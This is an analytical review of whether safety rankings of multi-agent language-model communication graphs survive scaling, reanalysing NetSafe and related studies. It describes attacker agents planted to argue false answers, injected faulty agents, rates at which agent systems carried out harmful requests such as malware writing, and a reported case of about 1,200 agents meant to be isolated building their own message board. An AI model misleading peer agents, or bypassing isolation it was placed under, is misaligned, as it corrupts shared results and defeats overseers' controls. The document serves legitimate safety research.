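# Whether safety rankings of agent communication graphs hold in larger networks

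## How small studies rank communication graphs, and what growth changes

In a multi-agent system of language models, several models, called agents, work on one task by sending each other text. The communication graph, or topology, shows which agents read which other agents' messages. Its nodes are the agents, and its links are the channels between them. Because one agent's answer becomes another's input, a mistake or a lie can spread along the links, and some graphs may slow that spread more than others.

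Researchers usually compare the safety of communication graphs using very few agents. They build several small graphs, put one dishonest agent in each, and rank the graphs from safest to least safe. Designers of larger systems can rely on that ranking only if it still holds with ten or a hundred times as many agents.

*Web Weaver* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that published and deployed systems typically have 2 to 10 agents. Much larger groups now occur, sometimes unplanned. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files over a message board they had made themselves, according to the outside evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A safety ranking of communication graphs based on six agents is weak evidence about a group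 like that.

### Five graphs with six agents

These examples use six agents, numbered 1 to 6. In a chain, agent 1 exchanges messages with 2, 2 with 3, and so on up to 6. A cycle adds a link between 6 and 1, which closes the chain into a ring. In a star, agent 1 is the hub and is linked to each of the other five, which have no links to each other. An agent with only one link, like these five, is a leaf. In a binary tree, each agent has at most two agents linked below it. Agent 1 is at the top, with 2 and 3 below it, 4 and 5 below 2, and 6 below 3. In a complete graph, every agent is linked to every other, which takes 15 links for six agents. Some papers call the complete graph "fully connected" or a "mesh".

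An agent's degree is the number of agents it has a direct link to. The path length between two agents is the number of links on the shortest route between them, and the diameter is the largest path length in the graph. In the six-agent chain, the two end agents have degree 1, the others have degree 2, and the diameter is 5, because a message from agent 1 has to cross five links to reach agent 6.

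Studies sometimes use the same name for different communication graphs. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) treats the order in which agents act and the way their outputs are finally combined as part of the topology, and there is a good case for doing so. The chain, for example, differs across three studies. In *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), neighbours in a chain read each other, so six agents have ten one-way channels. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026), the chain only passes work forward, so six agents would need five channels, and an attacker in last place would have no later agent to mislead. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), each agent in the chain sees the answers of all the agents before it. With six agents, this makes 15 channels, half as many as in a complete graph,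 and every later agent is one step from the first.

The graphs that studies call stars also differ. Yu and colleagues report a network efficiency of 0.833 for their star. Network efficiency is the average, over all pairs of agents, of one divided by the path length between them. A true star of six agents has an efficiency of 0.667. The reported figure fits a wheel, which is a star whose outer agents are also linked in a ring. A wheel has the same hub and diameter as a star but twice as many links.

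### The same graphs with 60 and 600 agents

Each cell below gives the value at 6, 60 and 600 agents. Links run both ways, and each level of the tree is full before the next begins.

| Graph | Diameter | Mean degree | Maximum degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 / 59 / 599 | 1.67 / 1.97 / 2.00 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Cycle | 3 / 30 / 300 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Star | 2 / 2 / 2 | 1.67 / 1.97 / 2.00 | 5 / 59 / 599 |
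| Binary tree | 4 / 10 / 17 | 1.67 / 1.97 / 2.00 | 3 / 3 / 3 |
| Complete | 1 / 1 / 1 | 5 / 59 / 599 | 5 / 59 / 599 |

With six agents, some of these graphs are almost identical. Replacing the binary tree's link between agents 2 and 5 with a link between 4 and 5 turns it into a chain, and the diameters of the two graphs differ by one. At 600 agents, the chain has a diameter of 599 and the tree has a diameter of 17. The star's diameter is 2 at both sizes, while the cycle's grows from 3 to 300.

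Graphs with the same mean degree can have very different structures. A chain, a star and a binary tree with the same number of agents all have one fewer link than agents, and so the same mean degree. Yet the hub of a 600-agent star has 599 neighbours, while no agent in a chain has more than two. An experimenter who finds that a six-agent chain resists an attacker well could credit its few links, its long distances or its lack of a hub. These explanations are hard to tell apart with only five six-agent graphs, and they lead to very different predictions for 600 agents.

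### What a study scores, and when a ranking holds

In a small safety study, every agent gets the same question, such as whether a factual statement is true. One agent, the attacker, is given a wrong answer and instructed to defend it with reasons. All agents first answer alone. Then, for a fixed number of rounds, they read their neighbours' answers and answer again. Yu and colleagues, whose set-up is typical, used one attacker, five normal agents and ten rounds. Instead of using an attacker, other studies plant a false claim in one agent's input or include a faulty agent, which errs without intent.

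The experimenter then scores only the normal agents, since the attacker is wrong on purpose. A common score is joint accuracy, the share of the normal agents' answers that are correct. If four of five normal agents get a question right, joint accuracy on that question is 80%. The experimenter averages joint accuracy over many questions to get one score per graph, then ranks the graphs by score.

Which communication graph ranks as most robust depends on the measure. Parks and Alharthi had agents update a small record over 12 steps, once normally and once with a disturbed starting value. The disturbance changed the chain's final result least and the star's most, with the mesh in between. The order reversed for accumulated error in the undisturbed task, where the star did best and the chain did worst.

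Even with the measure fixed, "the ranking holds at larger size" can mean several things. The strict reading is that every graph keeps its place. A weaker reading is that the best and worst graphs stay the same, which may be all a designer needs. Even if the order doesn't change, the gaps between graphs can. If a lead of 15 points shrinks to one, the safer graph may no longer be worth its drawbacks. A difference too small to notice among six agents can also become decisive among 600.

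The usual way to put a number on the agreement between two orders is Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of items and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. With C pairs in agreement, D pairs in disagreement and n items,

tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The diameters in the table give an example. From longest to shortest, the order is chain, tree, cycle, star, complete at six agents and chain, cycle, tree, star, complete at 60. Of the ten pairs among the five graphs, nine agree and one, tree against cycle, has swapped, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The tree and the cycle have equal diameters from 10 to 13 agents, and the cycle's is longer from 14 agents on. If safety depended only on diameter, a test with six agents would therefore put these two graphs in the wrong order for a system of 20.

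Small numbers of graphs limit what tau can establish. Five graphs have 120 possible orders, and five of those orders reach a tau of 0.8 or more against any given ranking. A random order would therefore agree this closely only about 4% of the time, which makes such a result respectable evidence. Three graphs have only six possible orders, so a random one matches perfectly one time in six. If a perfect reversal also counts as a finding, a random order qualifies a third of the time. Parks and Alharthi, who compared predicted and measured orders of three graphs with a related coefficient, concede that "three ranks offer essentially no statistical power".

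Tau also counts a swapped pair the same way whether the two graphs were far apart or nearly level. In the same experiment, the mesh and the star had mean accumulated errors of 1,241 and 1,184, with standard deviations of about 950 over 100 trials each. A repeat could easily reverse their order, and tau would count that as a change in the ranking.

### Three ways to grow a test

Suppose an experimenter has tested graphs with six agents, ranked them, and wants to repeat the test with 600. The table specifies the graphs, but not the number of attackers or how many messages each agent should read.

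One way to enlarge the network is to keep a single attacker and add normal agents. In a complete graph, the attacker then supplies one of the five messages a normal agent reads in the small test (20%) and one of 599 in the large test (less than 0.2%). In a chain, the attacker's neighbour still reads the attacker and one other agent at any length, but most of the group ends up farther away as the chain grows. In a star, an attacker at the hub is the only agent that each leaf reads, whatever the network's size. If the experimenter places the attacker at random, its chance of landing on the hub falls from 1 in 6 to 1 in 600. The star's average score could therefore rise steeply with size while its worst case stays just as bad.

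Another option is to keep attackers at one in six, so that a network of 60 agents has ten and a network of 600 has a hundred. The complete graph then changes little, since attackers still write about 17% of what each normal agent reads. Distance no longer protects agents in the chain. If every sixth agent is an attacker, no normal agent is more than five links from one, so the diameter of 599 hardly affects the result. A hundred attackers can also support each other's claims, which the lone attacker in a small test cannot. Which assumption suits a real system depends on the threat. One stolen account is more like the single-attacker case, while a flaw in a model that all the agents share is more like the fixed proportion. The share of attackers could then be much higher than one in six.

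The remaining option is to add agents while each agent keeps the same number of neighbours. Chains, cycles and binary trees already grow this way. Stars and complete graphs cannot, because the hub of a star and every agent in a complete graph must link to every other agent. To keep the reading load of the six-agent complete graph, an experimenter would have to give each of 600 agents five neighbours, which makes a different graph. At most 426 agents, including the starting agent, can be reached within four links, so the diameter is at least 5, compared with 1 for a complete graph. A claim about how "the complete graph" behaves at scale could refer to the 600-agent complete graph, which keeps only the short distances of the six-agent original, or to the five-neighbour graph, which keeps only its reading load.

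The number of rounds also has to grow with the network. A claim crosses one link per round, so after ten rounds an attacker at the end of a 600-agent chain can have influenced at most ten other agents. The remaining 589 would still give their undisturbed answers, and the chain would look almost perfectly safe because the experiment stopped early. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, deal with this by allowing up to 2D + 1 rounds on a graph of diameter D for tasks that need agreement across the whole group. The limit is 3 rounds for a complete graph of any size and 5 for a star, but 1,199 for a chain of 600. They tested up to 100 agents, and left out the sequential chain at 50 and 100 because it would have taken more than 40 rounds.

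### The message load of a complete graph

Large chains are slow to test. Complete graphs are quick to test but require many messages, because each agent reads a message from every other agent in every round. The total per round is n(n − 1), or 30 messages with six agents, 3,540 with 60 and 359,400 with 600. In the largest group, each agent has 599 messages to read before it can answer again. In a star, only the hub reads that many, and each leaf reads one.

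An agent's reading load depends on message length. In the protocol of Yu and colleagues, an agent receives each neighbour's full answer and reasons in a reply of up to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If every reply reached that limit, an agent in a complete graph would read about 5,000 tokens per round in a group of six, 60,000 in a group of 60 and 613,000 in a group of 600. All 600 agents together would read about 368 million tokens per round. Actual replies are probably much shorter, but they would have to be very short to make the reading load small in the largest group.

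Orogat and colleagues ran complete graphs of 100 agents without an attacker. One three-round agreement task used about 2.6 million tokens, compared with 24,000 for four agents. The 100-agent run averaged roughly 100 tokens per message, so these agents cannot have been exchanging arguments as long as the six-agent protocol permits.

An experimenter can reduce how much each agent has to read by cutting messages to bare answers, by letting each agent read a random sample of the others, or by adding a step that summarises the discussion. Each of these changes the test. Bare answers remove the attacker's reasons, its main means of persuasion. Sampling turns the complete graph into one of fixed degree. A summariser acts as a hub, so the outcome depends heavily on what it leaves out. If the experimenter changes nothing, prompts will be roughly a hundred times longer than in the small study, and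 the agents' accuracy will partly reflect how well the model handles very long prompts.

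## The NetSafe ranking at six agents and its extension to about ten

NetSafe, by Yu and colleagues, ranks five graphs of six agents on three tasks, then adds agents as a first test of larger networks. The first version dates from October 2024 and the final one from July 2025, and nearly all the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Newer models would probably get different scores, but the order of the graphs, which is the main concern here, might still carry over.

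### How a run works

NetSafe follows the usual procedure, in which agents first answer alone and then revise after reading their neighbours' responses. Each agent also writes a short summary for its own memory. The first answer counts as turn 1 of ten, so agents revise nine times. Yu and colleagues ran each test three times and averaged the joint accuracy of the five normal agents at turn 10.

Normal agents have instructions to consider every view carefully and update their answer if they find another agent's reasoning valid. The attacker must present its wrong answer as its own opinion and explain why any agent that disagrees is mistaken. In one published exchange, the agents had to judge whether the first law of thermodynamics states that energy cannot be created or destroyed. An attacker argued that the statement was false because it left out that energy can change form. A normal agent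 that had correctly answered "true" accepted this argument by turn 4 and still repeated it at turn 10.

The three tasks are Fact (153 true-or-false statements written by GPT), CSQA (127 multiple-choice questions about common sense) and GSMath (113 multi-step school maths problems). The prompt that generated Fact asked only for correct statements, so presumably the right answer is always "true" and the attacker always argues for "false".

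The attackers were told to defend wrong answers but ended up giving the right ones about half the time. In the first version of their paper, Yu and colleagues plotted each agent's accuracy on Fact in the chain, the cycle and the star. The attacker's accuracy jumped by an average of 36 points at the second turn and then settled near 50%. A human attacker, or a model trained to deceive, would be unlikely to give in so easily.

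### Final accuracy with one attacker

The table gives the final joint accuracy in per cent.

| Graph | Fact | CSQA | GSMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 84.18 | 65.35 | 83.72 |
| Complete | 80.39 | 58.27 | 85.84 |
| Cycle | 78.17 | 61.42 | 83.89 |
| Binary tree | 75.03 | 57.48 | 83.01 |
| Star | 66.80 | 53.54 | 84.78 |

On Fact and CSQA, the chain is safest and the star is least safe. The two rankings differ only in the order of the complete graph and the cycle, so Kendall's tau between them is 0.8. On GSMath, the maths task, the complete graph is safest and the star is second. This ranking is unrelated to the other two, with a tau of 0 against Fact and −0.2 against CSQA.

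Much of the ranking on GSMath could be noise. Only 2.8 points separate the best graph from the worst, which is about three questions out of 113. Agents give their first answers before reading any messages, so the differences between graphs at that point roughly show how much scores vary by chance. Those differences are 1.1 points on GSMath, 1.6 on Fact and 1.7 on CSQA. Yu and colleagues also report variances of around 0.001 across the three runs. If they measured accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is about 3 points, more than the whole range on GSMath. On Fact, the star's 8-point gap to the next graph looks too large to be noise, but the order of the complete graph, cycle and tree is less certain because they span only 5.4 points.

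The attack also did little damage on maths, which left little room for the graphs to differ in how well they resisted it. Averaged over the five graphs, accuracy fell between the first and last turns by 17 points on Fact, about 5 on CSQA and under 3 on GSMath.

Final accuracy also combines two effects of discussion, which can improve answers or spoil them. With no attacker, the star and the complete graph both reach 89.38% on GSMath, while the chain reaches 87.61%. The loss caused by the attacker is each graph's score without an attacker minus its score under attack. On GSMath, this loss is 3.5 points for the complete graph, 3.9 for the chain, 4.6 for both the tree and the star, and 4.9 for the cycle. The star therefore ranks second on maths because its score without an attacker is high, although the complete graph and the chain both lose less. On Fact, ranking the graphs by loss gives the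 same order as ranking them by final accuracy, with a loss of 9.5 points for the chain and 26.1 for the star.

Even so, safety rankings may depend on the task. The post *architecture matters for multi agent security* describes tests of different roles, communication graphs and memory designs with six models on three misuse benchmarks. The graph that was safest in one environment was the riskiest in another. These tests measured whether a system would carry out harmful requests, not whether its agents would believe a false claim.

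Yu and colleagues also had attackers defend stereotypes, but this produced no useful ranking. With one attacker, normal agents in every graph rejected the stereotypes at least 99.8% of the time by the last turn. The chain-first, star-last ranking comes from tests with false factual claims that were plausible to GPT-4o-mini.

### Two attackers and a second model

The appendix gives results for six-agent groups with two attackers and four normal agents. It also reports a repeat of the one-attacker Fact test with Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from the same period. The table again shows final joint accuracy in per cent.

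| Graph | Fact, two attackers | CSQA, two attackers | GSMath, two attackers | Fact, one attacker, Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 81.37 | 63.58 | 82.74 | 28.57 |
| Complete | 58.50 | 40.87 | 73.45 | 18.87 |
| Cycle | 71.73 | 55.31 | 79.65 | 15.09 |
| Binary tree | 63.40 | 42.13 | 68.14 | 20.02 |
| Star | 57.03 | 38.98 | 73.23 | 9.43 |

Adding a second attacker lowers the complete graph's score on Fact by 22 points and drops it from second place to fourth, barely ahead of the star. The chain loses only 3 points. Each normal agent in the complete graph now reads messages from two attackers and three honest agents, instead of one attacker and four honest agents. The complete graph's good result with one attacker seems to depend on that four-to-one honest majority, so a designer who expects more than one compromised agent should not rely on its second-place ranking.

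The rankings agree more closely across tasks when there are two attackers. Fact and CSQA now give identical rankings, and tau between either of them and GSMath is 0.6. This supports the idea that the odd maths ranking came from a weak attack. The chain is now safest on all three tasks, though the tree replaces the star as the least safe graph on maths.

The chain may have resisted a second attacker partly because of where the attackers were placed. In the published examples with two attackers, the attackers are the first two agents in the numbering. If Yu and colleagues did the same in the chain, the attackers sat side by side at one end, and only one normal agent read an attacker's output directly, as with a single attacker. In the tree, the attackers would be at the root and one of its children, and three of the four normal agents would read output from at least one of them. Two attackers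 at opposite ends of the chain, or one in the middle, would have been a harder test.

Claude 3 Haiku was much easier to mislead. Its first answers on Fact were right 76% to 79% of the time, but its final accuracy was below 30% in every graph, far worse than guessing on true-or-false questions. The chain still ranked first and the star last, but the three graphs in the middle changed order, which gives a tau of 0.6 with the GPT-4o-mini ranking.

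The Haiku ranking also depends on the turn at which the experimenter stops. At turn 3, the complete graph was the least safe, with 35% accuracy against 40% for the star and 72% for the chain. By turn 10, the complete graph had overtaken both the star and the cycle, and tau between the rankings at turns 3 and 10 is only 0.4. The chain's accuracy fell more slowly, reaching 42% at turn 6 and 29% at turn 9.

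Yu and colleagues tested a third model, Llama 3.1 70B, on only some combinations of graph and task. On Fact they tested only the tree, so there is no Llama ranking for that task. On stereotypes, which GPT-4o-mini had resisted almost completely, Llama's accuracy fell from about 96% to around 70%. The chain had the lowest accuracy of the three graphs tested, at 69.3%, compared with 70.3% for the complete graph and 72.7% for the tree. These gaps are small, but they don't support the chain's lead.

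### The graph labelled "star"

The graph that finished last on Fact and CSQA was probably a wheel, because Yu and colleagues report a network efficiency for it that matches a wheel's. In a six-agent wheel, ten of the 15 pairs of agents are one link apart and five are two links apart, so the efficiency is (10 + 5/2)/15 = 0.833, compared with 0.667 for a pure star.

Eigenvector centrality, which scores an agent highly if it has links to other high-scoring agents, also suggests that the "star" is a wheel. The reported value for the attacker is 0.544, which is the value for the hub of a six-agent wheel. The hub of a pure star would score 0.707. The runs may have used a different graph from the one used in these calculations, but that seems unlikely.

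The difference matters when applying the result to a system with one coordinator and several separate workers. If the coordinator is the attacker, each worker in a pure star hears only from the attacker. In a wheel, each outer agent also reads two other outer agents, so two of its three incoming messages come from agents that started out honest. A pure star with an attacker at the hub might therefore do worse than the 66.80% in the table. With an attacker at the edge, only the hub would read the false claim directly, and it would also hear from four honest agents. NetSafe has no results for either case.

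The mislabelled graph also affects the study's main explanation. Yu and colleagues conclude that less connected graphs are safer, and they count the star among the highly connected ones. That description fits a wheel of six agents, which has ten links, but a pure star has only five, the same as a chain and the fewest that can connect six agents.

Even with the wheel correctly identified, the number of links explains little of the ranking. The chain and the binary tree both have five links, but the chain scores 9 points higher on Fact. The complete graph has 15 links and comes second. Yu and colleagues compared network efficiency with final accuracy and found a tau of −0.20 on Fact, −0.40 on CSQA and 0.80 on GSMath. All three values would be strongly negative if better-connected graphs were reliably less safe.

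### Where the attacker sits

In the main runs, the attacker was at the hub of the wheel, the root of the tree and the end of the chain. It had only one neighbour in the chain, whereas all five normal agents read its messages in the wheel, so the ranking could partly reflect the attacker's position. Placement cannot matter in a cycle or a complete graph because every position is equivalent.

The study's own correlations support this. Tau between the attacker's eigenvector centrality and final accuracy is −0.90 on both Fact and CSQA. On both tasks, accuracy falls as the attacker becomes more central, and the only exception is that the cycle and the complete graph tie in centrality. Yu and colleagues took the negative sign as a failure of the measure. They preferred their own measure, which is based on how many shortest paths the attacker lies on and has an average tau of 0.367 over the three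 tasks. But they counted a low value of that measure as safe, so a positive tau means a correct prediction. If low centrality is also counted as safe, its average tau is 0.57, which makes it the better predictor.

A direct test in the appendix gives a different picture. Yu and colleagues moved the attacker in three of the graphs and repeated CSQA.

| Graph | Main position | Final accuracy (%) | Other position | Final accuracy (%) |
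|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | End | 65.35 | Second place | 67.50 |
| Binary tree | Root | 57.48 | Root's left child | 58.03 |
| Star (wheel) | Hub | 53.54 | Outer agent | 55.46 |

Moving the attacker changed the scores by about 2 points or less, and the order of all five graphs on CSQA stayed the same wherever the attacker was placed. This is good evidence that placement alone did not produce the ranking. The wheel remained the least safe graph even with the attacker at the edge, where it has three neighbours instead of the five it has at the hub.

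These runs are noisy, however. With the attacker in second place, the chain's accuracy jumped by 5 points between turns 7 and 8, and it finished higher than a chain with no attacker (65.75%). In the wheel, accuracy with the attacker at the edge stayed close to 60% from turn 4 to turn 8, then fell 5 points in the last two turns. If the experiment had stopped at turn 8, moving the attacker away from the hub would have raised final accuracy by about 5 points. Yu and colleagues did not repeat the test on Fact, where the graphs differed most, and did not test an attacker in the middle of the chain or at a leaf of the tree.

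### From six agents to ten

Yu and colleagues then varied the numbers of attackers and normal agents. They conclude that extra attackers do serious harm and that extra normal agents help little or can even make matters worse. They call this a "security bottleneck". In the abstract they go further and state that "highly connected and larger systems are more vulnerable" to the spread of an attack.

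The test of extra attackers used GSMath. In the complete graph, accuracy fell from 89.38% with no attackers to 44.25% with five. The attackers probably replaced normal agents, keeping the total at six, because 89.38% matches the score for six normal agents elsewhere in the study, and 44.25% is exactly 50 out of 113 questions, which fits a single remaining normal agent. If the total did stay at six, the test shows that one normal agent surrounded by five attackers often gives in, but it does not test the effect of network size.

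Yu and colleagues add that the chain was the most accurate in five of the six settings. If the settings ran from zero to five attackers, it could have led in at most four, because in their tables it is less accurate than both the star and the complete graph when there were no attackers or only one.

The test of extra normal agents did enlarge the group, to as many as ten agents, with nine normal agents and one attacker. It used the Fact dataset. The text gives accuracy figures for two graphs. For the binary tree, accuracy rises from 78.17% to 83.94%, then falls to 82.57%. For the star, it falls from 75.03% to 74.88%, then to 71.1% as the number of normal agents increases from seven to nine.

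The starting values for the binary tree and the star are wrong. In the main results for five normal agents, 78.17% is the cycle's value and 75.03% is the binary tree's. The tree should start at 75.03% and the star at 66.80%. Either the two series are mislabeled or their first values are wrong.

If the names are wrong, the series labelled "star" is really the tree, and its accuracy falls 4 points as the group grows from six agents to ten. If only the first value is wrong, the star's accuracy rises from 66.80% to 74.88% and then falls to 71.1%, still 4 points above where it started. The second reading fits the paper's wording better, because Yu and colleagues call 74.88% the star's peak, and a series that starts at 75.03% cannot peak at 74.88%. On that reading, both graphs were safer with ten agents than with six, and the star's results no longer support the claim that adding normal agents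 eventually lowers accuracy.

Both series fall between eight and ten agents, the one labelled "tree" by 1.4 points and the one labelled "star" by 3.8 points. The 1.4-point decline is no larger than the differences between first answers on Fact. Results for two more sizes, such as 15 and 20 agents, would have shown whether this was the start of a trend.

The growth test can confirm at most one comparison in the ranking. The series labelled "tree" is 9 points above the one labelled "star" with eight agents and 11 points above with ten. This means that the tree keeps its lead over the star if the labels are right, or that the cycle keeps its lead over the tree if they are wrong. Checking the full ranking would require accuracy figures for all five graphs at each size, and the study has no table of these for eight or ten agents.

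One other result comes from a group larger than six, a grid of nine agents with one attacker. It finished at 85.57% on Fact, slightly above the six-agent chain. This result is of little use for judging the effect of growth, because there is no smaller grid to compare it with and the attacker makes up one ninth of the group instead of one sixth. At six agents, a star with two hubs scored 81.18%, compared with 66.80% for the graph with one hub. Adding a second hub may improve safety more than adding a few agents, but a single result on one task is weak evidence for this.

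### What nine updates do to a long chain

Distance from the attacker protected some agents. In the first version, Yu and colleagues found that agent 6's accuracy was about 10 points lower in the cycle, where it is the attacker's neighbour, than in the chain, where it is five links away. They concluded in the abstract that agents are safer when they are farther from the attacker on average, but wrote the opposite in a later heading. In the final version, they replaced that heading with a claim about size.

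Some of this protection is only delay. The last agent in a six-agent chain cannot encounter the false claim before turn 6, and then has only four more turns to change its answer. In a chain of ten, the largest size in the growth test, the last agent does not read a message that the attacker could have influenced until turn 10, when the experiment ends.

Stopping too soon would raise a longer chain's Fact score. In a 60-agent chain with an attacker at one end, the attacker can reach at most 9 of the 59 normal agents in the same nine updates. If those nine did as badly as the normal agents in the six-agent chain, and the rest kept their first-answer accuracy of about 93%, joint accuracy would be 92%, compared with 84% for six agents.

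Even if all nine agents within reach gave only wrong answers, joint accuracy would still be 79%, higher than the six-agent cycle's score on Fact. With 600 agents, it would be 92%.

The attacker's claim spreads faster in the other graphs than in the chain. In a complete graph of 60, or in a wheel with the attacker at the hub, every normal agent reads the attacker's message at the first update. In a binary tree with the attacker at the root, the claim can reach all 60 agents within five updates. In a cycle, it can reach 18 normal agents in nine updates, twice as many as in the chain. With a fixed limit of nine updates, the chain would almost certainly still rank first at 60 agents.

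A fair test would need at least 59 updates for the 60-agent chain, and more for the last agents to settle. Networks of six agents had not clearly settled after nine updates. Between turns 7 and 10 on Fact, accuracy was still falling in all five graphs, by 1.7 points in the chain and by 3.4 to 3.8 points in the cycle, tree and star. Reporting accuracy by distance from the attacker would also help, since agents close to the attacker could then be compared across chains of any length, without agents the attack has not reached raising the average.

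## Repeating the comparison at small size with other tasks and faults

NetSafe ranks graphs of six agents under one kind of attack, and even under that attack the order changed when the task was maths. The order should at least hold in other experiments of about the same size before anyone extends it to 60 or 600 agents. Four studies of systems with two to five agents can be used to check this with other tasks and faults. Their results mostly conflict with NetSafe's, and also with each other.

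### One faulty agent in existing systems

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared three structures. A linear system passes work from agent to agent in one direction. In a flat system, all agents talk to each other. A hierarchical system has an agent that directs or judges the others, which may also talk to each other. They took two published systems for each structure and made one working agent in each system faulty.

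| Structure | System | Agents | Faulty agent | Agent giving the final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT | 5 | Code engineer | Test engineer |
| Linear | Self-collaboration | 3 | Coder | Tester |
| Flat | Camel | 2 | Assistant | User |
| Flat | SPP | 2 to 5 | Programmer | AI assistant |
| Hierarchical | MAD | 3 | Debater | Judge |
| Hierarchical | AgentVerse | 4 | Solver | Critic |

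The study introduced errors with two methods, AutoTransform and AutoInject. In AutoTransform, a language model rewrites the agent's role description so that the agent still does its job but makes mistakes that are hard to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged, but intercepts its messages and replaces some of the lines with wrong ones. This lets the experimenter control the exact amount of error, which by default is a fifth of the lines in every message the agent sends.

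The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models. The tasks were programming, trick questions in maths, translation, and judging which of two chatbot answers was better. With one faulty agent, average scores on a scale from 0 to 100 fell by 5.51 points in hierarchical systems, 10.54 in flat ones and 23.72 in linear ones. The order was the same for both models and both ways of adding errors.

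Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's resilience to the agent at the top. In MAD, a judge sees answers from two debaters, so it can compare one debater's mistake with the other's answer. In a linear system such as MetaGPT, the tester sees only the faulty engineer's code.

The comparison is weaker evidence about graphs than it looks. Self-collaboration and SPP only write code, so on the other three tasks MetaGPT is the only linear system and Camel the only flat one. Camel has two agents, and at that size a complete graph, a star and a two-way chain are identical.

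Code was also the most fragile task, with an average loss of 22.56 points, against 9.89 for maths, 5.42 for judging answers and 4.70 for translation. It makes up two of the five combinations of system and task in both the linear and flat groups, but two of eight in the hierarchical group. If all combinations counted equally, the larger share of code would add about 2.4 points to the linear and flat losses. That is far too little to explain the 18-point gap between linear and hierarchical systems, but it could account for half of the 5-point gap between flat and hierarchical ones.

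Some of the added errors improved results. In MAD, they raised the score for judging answers by up to 12.1%, apparently because an obvious mistake broke up a repetitive debate. Most of the reported gains came from the two hierarchical systems, so their small average loss includes accidental improvements that offset some of the real damage.

Changing agents' instructions could matter as much as changing the graph. In Self-collaboration, a linear system, a faulty coder cut programming accuracy from 76.2% to 43.3% with AutoTransform and to 40.9% with AutoInject. Huang and colleagues then added to every agent's role description that it could challenge what it received, and accuracy recovered to 70.7% and 72.0% with the same graph. The remaining loss of 4 to 6 points, on the hardest of the four tasks, was about the same as the hierarchical systems' average loss across all four.

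### A second copy of the evidence

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that hierarchical teams ranked last. They introduced faults into the messages rather than the agents, so messages could arrive late, incomplete, altered, out of date or not at all. The 100 tasks included operating websites, repairing software and doing office work, and the teams ran on three recent models. In nearly 16,000 runs with a fault, flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks, sequential teams, which match the linear structure, completed 3.3%, and hierarchical teams completed 3.2%.

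The two studies use the words "flat" and "hierarchical" for different graphs. In the sequential team of Zhou and colleagues, a planner instructs a worker, which gathers evidence and passes it through a verifier to a deciding agent. Their flat team is the same chain with one extra link, which carries the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent. Their hierarchical team has a supervisor and a single worker. The supervisor depends on one message from that worker, whereas the judge in MAD can compare answers from two agents doing the same job.

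Both results make sense if a system's protection depends on whether its deciding agent has a version of the evidence that the fault has not affected. MAD's judge and the flat team's deciding agent have one, but MetaGPT's tester and the lone worker's supervisor do not.

A second copy from the same worker is enough when a message gets lost on the way, but if the worker is lying or mistaken, both copies contain the error and only a different worker's answer can help. The flat team that did well against lost messages has only one worker, so it would probably do little better than the sequential team if that worker were dishonest.

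The flat teams' lead also depends on where the faults occur. The experimenters damaged messages at three stages: the request to the worker, the observation returned by a tool or website, and the handoff of evidence to the verifier or supervisor. The extra link helped only at the handoff. When a handoff message failed to arrive, flat teams were ahead by about 66.5 percentage points. At the other two stages, the difference was below 0.7 points.

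Five of the six fault conditions behind the headline figures affected the handoff, and the copy on the extra link always stayed intact. If messages had gone missing equally often at all three stages, the flat team's lead would have been about 22 points instead of 50. The scoring was also strict, since in one published run an agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence, and the run counted as a failure even though the final answer matched the expected one.

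Some tasks let a team recover lost information. In website administration, the worker looks up tables repeatedly, so it can replace an observation that never arrived. Sequential and hierarchical teams succeeded in 35% to 76% of comparable runs after losing an observation, but in none after losing the handoff. In the forum, software and office tasks, the agents had no later step for looking again, and no team succeeded after losing an observation.

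The effect of each type of damage also depends on the task. In flat teams, altered content caused failure in 99.6% of shopping runs but only 3.1% of software repairs, while incomplete content caused failure in 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of software repairs. A designer who tested a flat team on software repair using only altered messages would therefore think it nearly immune to damage and miss its vulnerability to incomplete content.

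### Harmful requests from a user

*Architecture matters for multi agent security* tests how systems respond to a user who asks for something harmful, with no dishonest agents or lost messages. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that GPT-4o systems carried out in full.

| Benchmark | Harmful requests | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART (using websites) | 100 | 10.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
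| RedCode-Gen (writing malware) | 160 | 9.4 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 20.6 |
| OS-Harm (using a desktop computer) | 44 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 13.6 |

Of the three graphs, the star is the riskiest on BrowserART and the safest on the other two benchmarks. Kendall's tau between BrowserART and each of the other two is −0.33, although three graphs are too few to conclude much from it.

The published rates have no uncertainty intervals. Treating the requests as independent gives rough 95% intervals for BrowserART of 23% to 41% for the star, 10% to 24% for the chain and 3% to 14% for the mesh, so it is fairly certain that the star is the riskiest there. It is also fairly certain that the chain is the riskiest on RedCode-Gen, where its interval is 35% to 50% and the star's is 12% to 24%. On OS-Harm, the star completed four harmful requests and the chain seven, a difference too small to establish an order by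 itself. The chain was also the riskiest graph on OS-Harm with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, which makes that result somewhat more believable.

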